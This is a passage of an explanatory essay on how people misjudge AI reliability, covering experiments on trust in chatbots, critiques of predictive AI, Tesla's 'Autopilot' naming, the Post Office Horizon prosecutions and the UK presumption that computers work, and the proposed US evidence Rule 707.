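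To see whether this might happen with real models, the researchers scored how well the answers of eight models matched people's expectations, which they simulated with BERT. They also varied how much a wrong answer mattered. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. For a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure of its answer, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca.

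For such a cautious user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, which probably made people more confident in its wrong answers. The effect was small, and GPT-4 still had the best score for a user who needed to be 90 percent sure. Because the expectations were simulated, the result shows how overconfidence could make a better model riskier, but not how often it does.

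One of the real failures in the survey resembles the problem of trusting a chatbot's advice. Llama-2, an AI model from Meta, correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on. This made participants more confident that it could say which was clearly morally wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games for skipping school, but it got that question wrong.

Skilled professionals also misjudge what an AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux cite *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants had access to GPT-4. When the consultants misjudged whether a task was beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were less productive overall. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a study in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions, but their diagnoses became no more accurate because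 they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

These results show that misjudging an AI can be harmful, but they don't show that human projection caused the misjudgment. The consultants may have been impressed by GPT-4's success on harder work, or they may have accepted its answer because it was in front of them, as in automation bias.

### When expectations change but reliance does not

A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured what people would pay to use an AI after seeing it fail. In it, 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

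Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave people a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, as human projection would suggest. The averages were 23 cents and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated their expectations of AI before and after the task, using statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams did lower these ratings more than errors on hard ones.

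Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI's unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly what those weaknesses are. People readily rely on a calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, because they know what it can do. The pattern in this experiment was easy to spot because all the errors were at one end of the range, but chatbots' errors rarely follow such a clear pattern. The method could also have missed a small effect, because even the number of errors did not strongly affect bids.

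The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Among them, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test, but it fits Dreyfuss and Raux's formula, in which people who know less about an AI rely more on how hard a task is for humans.

### After the famous mathematics problems

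ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 are now obsolete, so their scores are little guide to what people can safely delegate to an AI today. The findings about people also need retesting, because users have had years of experience with chatbots since most of these experiments, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they come to understand AI better.

How hard a task is for people may also be a good guide to how well an AI will do it, at least for some work. OpenAI's agents, for example, completed a smaller share of research tasks that would take a person longer than of those that would take less time.

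People still seem to expect too much of AI on easy everyday tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that participants expected AI to save time on 18 of 24 tasks. AI help made difficult tasks about 26 seconds faster on average but did not speed up easy ones. However, this study measured time, and people can misjudge how long a task will take with AI while judging the AI's accuracy well.

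The public has now seen AI succeed at some of the hardest tasks. In September 2026, Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem before humans did. On a simple reading of the ability model, people should conclude that AI has enormous ability and will rarely fail at easier tasks.

But the model may not apply to problems this hard. Dreyfuss and Raux designed it for school mathematics, where harder problems separate strong solvers from weak ones more clearly. They note that the pattern would reverse for problems so hard that even very strong solvers almost never succeed. A success on one of these could be mostly luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the many famous problems that AI solved in 2026, but their experiments don't show what people infer from so many successes.

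It is also uncertain how far the added trust would extend beyond mathematics. If people generalise as they did in Vafa and colleagues' survey, news of a proof should increase their trust in AI on mathematics, perhaps on physics, and hardly at all on wage disputes. But a headline about beating the world's best mathematicians might change people's view of AI as a whole, which one quiz answer can't do. The woman might reason that an AI able to solve Navier–Stokes can surely handle a settlement offer. That would follow from the ability model only if she saw both tasks as tests of the same ability.

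High expectations could also make trust more fragile. In the invented example above, suppose someone is already 95 percent sure that an AI is a strong solver. Seeing it fail a hard problem should lower her confidence to 89 percent, but seeing it fail an easy one should lower it to 66 percent. People who have heard about the proofs may therefore react strongly when a chatbot gets a simple sum wrong, and may start to ignore its correct answers about deadlines.

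Recent polls don't settle these questions. In November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI will solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The answers can't show whether success in mathematics changes trust in AI on other tasks, because the question covers only mathematics. A month after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans held that view. People can hold it because they consider AI unreliable or because they consider it extremely capable.

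In the closest experiment, Guidi and colleagues found that reading about AI's performance on language and reasoning tasks did not significantly raise trust in imaginary AI systems. But the study was published in 2025, before AI had solved any of the famous problems. A direct test would show some people a report of a famous proof by AI and others an unrelated story. Each person would then decide whether to rely on an AI to add up unpaid wages, find a filing deadline and judge a settlement offer. The report should increase reliance on AI for all three tasks if people credit it with one general ability, but mainly for adding up the wages if they judge its abilities separately.

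## How do product names, marketing and news coverage spread credit between technologies?

When a program wins a famous game, reporters call it AI, and a company may use the same word to sell software for choosing job applicants. In his 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that this shared name helps bad products sell. "AI" covers a set of related technologies, some of which have made real, widely publicised progress. Companies exploit public confusion by putting the label on whatever they are selling.

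Narayanan's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. He called it a remarkable intellectual accomplishment that has "nothing in common" with a tool that claims to predict job performance. Some companies were selling software that assessed applicants from a 30-second video, using their body language and speech patterns instead of what they said. He described one such product as "essentially an elaborate random number generator".

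In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes and spacecraft. After a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and people call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive.

In the talk, Narayanan also explained why AI's accuracy varies with the task. Software can learn to match faces very accurately because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. It will always make some errors when it filters hate speech, because reasonable people disagree about what counts. Predicting how someone will perform in a job is harder still, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Advising the woman on her settlement offer involves both a judgment that reasonable people could dispute and a prediction.

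Narayanan said his explanation for why bad products sell was a hypothesis. His evidence concerns how well the products predict, not why people buy them. An employer might buy screening software simply because it costs less than having staff read thousands of applications. The experiment by Guidi and colleagues also counts slightly against the hypothesis, because reading about AI's performance did not significantly raise trust.

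### Thirteen thousand variables against four

Narayanan's main evidence came from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of American children and their families would turn out. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The 160 teams used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

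R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. Narayanan reported that most people expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent (1 − √0.8) smaller than the error from guessing the average.

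A formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a similar one, measured at age 9. The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain the low scores.

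Narayanan found the same pattern in COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, which has 137 features, with a formula that used only age and number of previous offences. Narayanan reports that COMPAS was 65 percent accurate and the formula 67 percent, a difference within the margins of error. Dressel and Farid also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

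That last finding depends on the conditions. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions, they got nearly identical results, but they also found that algorithms can outperform people (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020). The psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that critics of predictive AI should compare it with human judgment, which he says is inconsistent, biased and usually worse. Narayanan partly agrees. He objects that complex AI adds little to a simple formula and makes decisions harder to explain, but he notes that simple formulas often predict better than experts, so distrust of COMPAS doesn't justify rejecting every formula.

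### Does the argument still hold?

Narayanan claimed that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than a manual score based on a few features, and said he would change his mind if contrary evidence appeared. Research from 2026 mostly supports his claim, with some exceptions.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the Fragile Families data in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* and tried to predict 484 outcomes instead of six, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median improvement over a formula with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income (R² of 0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62). But for height, a formula using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did as well as the best model.

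These results come from the same families as the original contest, and Cantrell and colleagues used conventional machine learning. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on Dutch residents in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In their contest, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The organisers used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of new parents a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

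With government records on about 6 million people, the best model was a conventional one, built from many decision trees, which scored 0.59. It found 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of those it picked out had one. A language model adapted to the task scored 0.57, and so did a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) trained on people's life histories.

The winner still scored three times as high as a simple formula based on age, education and family circumstances, which got 0.19. This comparison probably overstates the complex models' advantage, so it is weaker evidence against Narayanan's claim than it looks. Several teams had chosen the probability cut-off for predicting a birth that gave their models the best score, while the simple formula used a fixed cut-off of 50 percent. A simple formula can also do well if people are asked the right question.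 In a separate survey of 1,382 people, a formula based only on whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best model.

The strongest recent evidence against Narayanan comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and used it to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage or a new job. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the best conventional model. Most of the gain was in timing, because the two models scored 61.6 and 58.2 percent on the event alone. Some of the predictions are also easy, since, for example, the event after starting military service is almost always finishing it.

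Even the criticism of video assessments may have gone too far. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to infer personality traits from photographs of MBA graduates. These traits predicted the graduates' careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. This suggests that a face can carry some statistical information about a career, but not that a video tool can judge an individual applicant fairly or well. Guenzel and colleagues also warn about discrimination.

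The claim that these technologies have little in common is the most dated part of the argument. LifeSentence is built on a general-purpose language model, so the same technology can now write an essay and forecast a divorce. But a technology that is reliable at one task may not be reliable at another, as the language model's result in the Dutch contest shows. Buyers still need to know how well a product does the job they want it for.

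Narayanan applies his "snake oil" criticism to software that makes high-stakes predictions about people. He told Fortune that the criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, which he considers useful for every knowledge worker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*).

A recruiter who refused to use an AI voice interviewer because video assessments had a bad reputation would be blaming one product for the failings of another. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in which applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. According to Chicago Booth, the experiment covered 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, and the AI only collected information,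 while people assessed every interview and made every hiring decision.

### What a product's name promises

A product's name can also lead people to trust it because they trust another technology. Tesla named a set of driver-assistance features "Autopilot" after the system in aircraft, which pilots continue to monitor. A driver who knows that pilots do this may take the name as a reminder to watch the road, but one who knows only that airliners are very safe may expect the car to drive itself.

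California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and violated state law. Tesla had also advertised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this or when the DMV ruled. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge in the case as saying the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had already changed one name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After the ruling, it stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing, avoiding a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

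Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). Whatever the argument's legal merit, there is a gap in the evidence, because a regulator can find a name misleading without measuring how much it changes anyone's driving. To test this, researchers could give drivers the same car under different names and record how often they look away from the road. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the AI called "Morgan" suggests that presentation can matter, although the name was not the only thing they changed.

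In a separate case, a federal appeals court threw out an order in October 2026 that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a group, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the judges did so because nobody had proved that all the customers saw the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider. The judges did not decide whether Tesla's statements were true, but someone who read only the headline might think they had cleared the company.

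### AI answers in familiar places

Most search engines now provide AI summaries, sometimes above the ordinary results. In the opinion piece *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) argues that AI answers gain credibility simply by appearing inside tools people already trust, such as search engines, email programs and document editors.

Some of that credit may be deserved, because an AI that can search the web has access to better information than one that can't. But search engines earned their reputation by finding relevant pages, and summarising those pages correctly is a different task. Suppose the woman searches for the deadline to file a wage claim. With a list of links, she might open the labour department's own page and see which state's rules she is reading. An AI summary could give her another state's deadline without any sign of the error.

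She could still click through and check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people do. Its 199 participants each received six factual multiple-choice questions, along with a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened Google's results. The chatbot got three answers right and three wrong, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

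Participants kept relying on wrong answers even though they could check them with one click. Whether they checked depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants checked nothing, while others checked everything, in some cases because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. A warm, friendly style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

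Participants who checked another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who checked ordinary web pages did not. This may be because Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions with confusing or contradictory search results. An official page should be more useful for a simpler question, such as a filing deadline.

The chatbot appeared on a survey page, so the experiment can't show whether a search engine's name makes an AI answer more believable. In a pilot, the search button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, and participants abandoned it for Google. They may have been loyal to a familiar product, or they may have preferred Google's results. A direct test of Bailey's argument would show the same AI answer to some people on a familiar search page and to others on an unknown website, and count how many in each group checked it.

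### How one result becomes a claim about AI

Narayanan blamed "credulous media" for helping companies advertise AI as the solution to every problem. He cited a survey in which Americans expected machines to take over all jobs within about ten years. The survey measured only what people believed, so it can't show that news coverage caused those beliefs.

Individual reports show how coverage can make a narrow result seem broader. If a writer refers to MAI-DxO only as "AI", readers may credit their own chatbot with its diagnostic scores. A writer may also replace the task with a more familiar one, as Euro Security did when it reported an experiment that mostly used striped images as a finding about answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

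Exaggeration can begin before a journalist is involved. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe "a threefold improvement" over the best competing models in predicting events and their timing, but they report results of 35.3 percent against 15.0, which is about 2.4 times as high. A reporter who repeated "threefold" without the percentages would also hide that the model was wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

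The headlines in this table are invented, but the results are real:

| Careless headline | Careful version |
|---|---|
| AI can predict who will have a baby | Using Dutch government records, the best model found 64 percent of people who had a child within three years, and 45 percent of its positive predictions were wrong |
| AI is better than people at hiring | Applicants for customer service jobs were 12 percent more likely to get an offer after an AI interview, but people made the decisions |
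| AI can't predict people's lives | Using survey data on several thousand US families, 160 teams failed to predict six outcomes accurately |

The last headline spreads distrust instead of credit. Narayanan came close to it when he concluded that AI "can't predict social outcomes", which goes further than his claim about simple formulas. Salganik and colleagues were more careful and limited their finding to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what test scores can establish, likewise rejects the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. It proposes the narrower conclusion that, with the data usually available, many outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but accuracy is very likely to be low.

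### Famous problems as a test

AI companies' most widely reported results are now in mathematics, and there are good reasons to consider unsolved problems a fair test of reasoning. Models can't have memorised published solutions, because there are none, whereas memorisation was the flaw that led OpenAI to abandon its old programming test. A solution may need a long chain of correct steps, and software such as Lean can check each one. Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so strength in mathematics is some evidence of strength elsewhere.

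The inference from mathematical ability to general reasoning ability is the weakest part of this case, since the Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were strong at computer tasks but weak at advanced mathematics. Companies can also choose which successes to announce.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in a declaration reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems, but argue that the companies' push to solve them "as a benchmark" is bad for mathematics, because solving a problem is only a means to understanding it. In the past, they write, a solution was a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. AI solutions often appear in a rush, before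 anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work behind them.

The medallists were not disputing the proofs or judging how reliable AI is at other tasks. A journalist would be stretching the evidence by citing their declaration as a reason to doubt a chatbot's legal advice, or a proof as a reason to trust it. A careful journalist reporting on a proof would name the system, explain who or what checked the result, and ask the company how many other problems the system failed to solve.

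## How do courts and public bodies come to presume that machines are right?

English courts have long presumed that mechanical instruments such as watches, speedometers and traffic lights were working unless there is evidence that they weren't. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed the same about computers. The side disputing a machine's reliability therefore has to produce evidence, whatever the judge thinks of the machine.

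The presumption makes sense for a watch. Watches are usually right, their owners soon notice when they stop, and it would be absurd to call a watchmaker to testify whenever a case depended on the time. Whether the same reasons apply to a computer depends on what it does and how easily people can spot its mistakes.

### From watches to computers

Parliament used to be more cautious about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the UK Government's call for evidence *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), required anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate.

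In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The Commission argued that the section missed the main causes of error, because most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entry mistakes. It also thought computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify. Courts already applied the presumption to speedometers and traffic lights, and the Commission saw no reason not to extend it to computers. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

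The legal comparison of computers with speedometers is an example of borrowed credibility. A speedometer measures one thing, and a driver can check it against another car's, whereas an accounting program does many things, and a fault may appear only when several events coincide. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, disproved the Commission's stronger argument, which was that serious computer errors are easy to notice.

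### The Post Office prosecutions

Horizon, which Fujitsu built, calculated how much cash and stock each Post Office branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it, to pay the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor.

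In 2010 a jury tried Seema Misra, who ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, for stealing £74,609. The evidence that the money was missing came from Horizon. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. He asked the jurors whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices for several years. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

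The prosecution used Horizon's record in other branches as evidence about hers, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches, that 10 subpostmasters steal in a given year, and that Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in 1 branch in 500, or 20 branches. Horizon is then right about 99.8 percent of branches. But investigators look only at the 30 branches with shortfalls, and 20 of those shortfalls are software errors. Even if Horizon made this mistake in only 1 branch in 10,000, 1 of the 11 suspects would be innocent. A jury needs to know how often a reported shortfall is real, which the system's general record doesn't measure.

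In principle, a defendant could rebut the presumption. According to the UK Government, she only has to show that the software may not have been working, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But in the Horizon cases, the other side had nearly all the evidence she would need. A subpostmaster saw totals on a screen, while Fujitsu had the detailed transaction records and a log of known errors. Misra's expert repeatedly asked for data and received only part of it.

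In the autumn of 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and warned in their notes that it could affect current court cases. Misra's branch had used an earlier version of Horizon, so this bug didn't explain her losses, but it would still have helped her challenge the claim that the system was robust.

Courts presumed that Horizon was right unless there was evidence of a fault. They then took its figures as proof of a loss, and the loss as evidence against the person who ran the branch. Each conviction could also make the next defendant's story seem less likely. After Misra's trial, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped it would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

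In 2019 the High Court found that the earlier version of Horizon was not remotely robust, that bugs could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

### How much was the presumption to blame?

It is hard to say how many of these convictions the presumption caused. Misra's jury heard experts dispute Horizon's reliability. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence, which could have misled a jury whatever the rule on computer evidence.

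Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either, because it was easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could probably have found someone to say the same about Horizon.

An older Post Office system, Capture, provides a partial test. It ran on individual branch computers in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. In the House of Lords proceedings recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, calls Capture's program "wrong" and says there are fewer than 30 cases. The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it. If those convictions were also wrongful, section 69's requirement to prove that a computer worked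 did not prevent them.

The presumption made it easier for the Post Office not to look for faults. A prosecutor who must prove that a system works has a reason to ask its makers about faults before the trial. The presumption weakens that reason, so the prosecutor may never ask, and the defendant may not know what to ask for.

### The case for trusting routine evidence

The best argument for the presumption is that courts handle so much digital evidence. The UK Government points out that such evidence is now common in prosecutions for fraud, rape and serious sexual offences, and in the many driving cases that courts hear. If Parliament brought back section 69, it could apply to text messages, emails and social media posts. A prosecutor might have to prove that a phone was working before showing the jury a threatening message that the defendant admits sending.

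Most of this evidence is probably sound, and some is easy to check. For example, the sender and recipient of a text message each have a copy. Proving that every device worked would delay trials and could exclude good evidence on a technicality. Defendants could suffer too, because Section 69 applied to whichever side wanted to use the document. A defendant with phone records to support her alibi would have had to meet the same test.

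The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules for criminal courts in England and Wales, has similar concerns. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case that uses a computer's output, that the computer worked.

Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, gave the Lords a reason to think stricter rules could work. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* records him reading from a letter in which the justice minister compared other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This is evidence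 against the most alarming predictions, but he didn't say how strictly courts apply the rules or what they cost.

### What England has changed so far

The UK Government asked in January 2025 whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely captures or records:

| Generated by software: reform would apply | Captured or recorded: reform would not apply |
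|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated detection of fraud or plagiarism | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports drawn from records that staff enter into devices | Breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from mobile phones |

The line between generating and recording keeps undisputed text messages out of the reform, which answers much of the argument about volume. But some of the examples fit it badly. A breathalyser's software calculates a number from a sensor's signal, so it generates its readout in the ordinary sense. A better reason to trust it is that the government approves each type of device used for evidence and the device checks its own calibration. Horizon's output had no such backing. A line between tested and untested systems might therefore work better, though somebody would have to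 decide how much testing was enough.

Responses were due by 15 April 2025. By February 2026 the government still hadn't proposed a change, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to add one to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first amendment would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*. She argued that a lone defendant can hardly detect a hidden flaw, let alone "look in the black box". She withdrew the amendment after the debate.

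In March she proposed a new version that took more account of the volume of evidence. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Under this test, the admitted text message would have gone straight to the jury, while the Post Office would have had to defend Horizon's figures once a subpostmaster reasonably disputed them.

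After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot told the House he had the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules rather than legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, although this would leave in place what he called the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable. Baroness Kidron, who also supported the amendment, asked how anyone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, and the bill has since become law.

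The rules now under discussion are narrower than either amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's agenda for May describes them as rules on "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer", meant to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting evidence in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under section 129, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party using it must prove that the information was accurate. But the same section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. Better compliance might therefore catch a clerk's typing error, but not a bug like Horizon's.

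The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include the draft. These rules, mostly in force since 5 October, change fifteen parts of the existing rules but not the part on hearsay, and they do not mention the presumption.

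Procedural rules may not be able to remove the presumption about computers. According to the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so if the same reasoning applies, removing it would take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court. The committee could still make the presumption easier to challenge, for example by requiring a party to give early notice of computer evidence.

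Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the minister would also deal with the rules in civil courts. Suppose the woman with the unpaid wages sued in England because her employer's timekeeping software had deleted some of her overtime. She would have her memory and perhaps a few text messages about late shifts to set against the employer's system logs. Even if she were right, she might struggle to show that the software was at fault.

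The presumption fits AI even less well than it fits accounting software. A watch that works properly tells the right time, so presuming that it worked means presuming that it was right. But a chatbot can run exactly as its developer intended and still invent a court decision, so a court that correctly presumed it was operating properly would learn almost nothing about whether its answer was true.

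### Rule 707 and the American approach

Federal judges in the United States have drafted a rule that would put the burden of showing that an AI's output is reliable on the party offering it. The existing Rule 702 requires an expert witness's evidence to be reliable, including any AI the expert relied on. But a party might avoid this test by presenting an AI's output through a witness who isn't an expert. In an abstract quoted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

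Rule 707 would close this gap. The first version appeared for public comment in August 2025, in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). It applied to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and exempted simple scientific instruments. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised version, which applies only to AI. Anyone offering such evidence without an expert witness would have to establish that it:

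- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

They would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

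The draft note that accompanies the rule comes close to rejecting borrowed credibility outright. Under the note, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether the opposing side has had enough information about how it works. The dangers it lists include "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

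The note's approach is also meant to avoid misplaced distrust. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but a party can overcome this by showing through an expert that the system has a low error rate. Evidence from an AI with excellent results on similar cases could therefore be admissible even if the AI's workings were obscure.

Deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI, raise the opposite worry, that jurors will stop believing genuine recordings. Furman describes a separate draft rule under which a party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. Like the English presumption, this rule requires the challenger to produce evidence first. It is easier to justify because people in a recording often know what they said or did, whereas a subpostmaster couldn't know what Horizon had done.

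Even so, Rule 707 might not have helped Misra. The revised version defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which probably excludes a program that adds up a branch's takings. The committee dropped "machine-generated" after most commenters called it too broad, but the narrower term would leave out much ordinary software that can also be wrong. Rule 707 also covers only evidence offered without an expert witness, and the prosecution at Misra's trial called a Fujitsu engineer.

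Some commenters on the rule told the committee that there was no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment until it had consulted technology experts. That decision put any version more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

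The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

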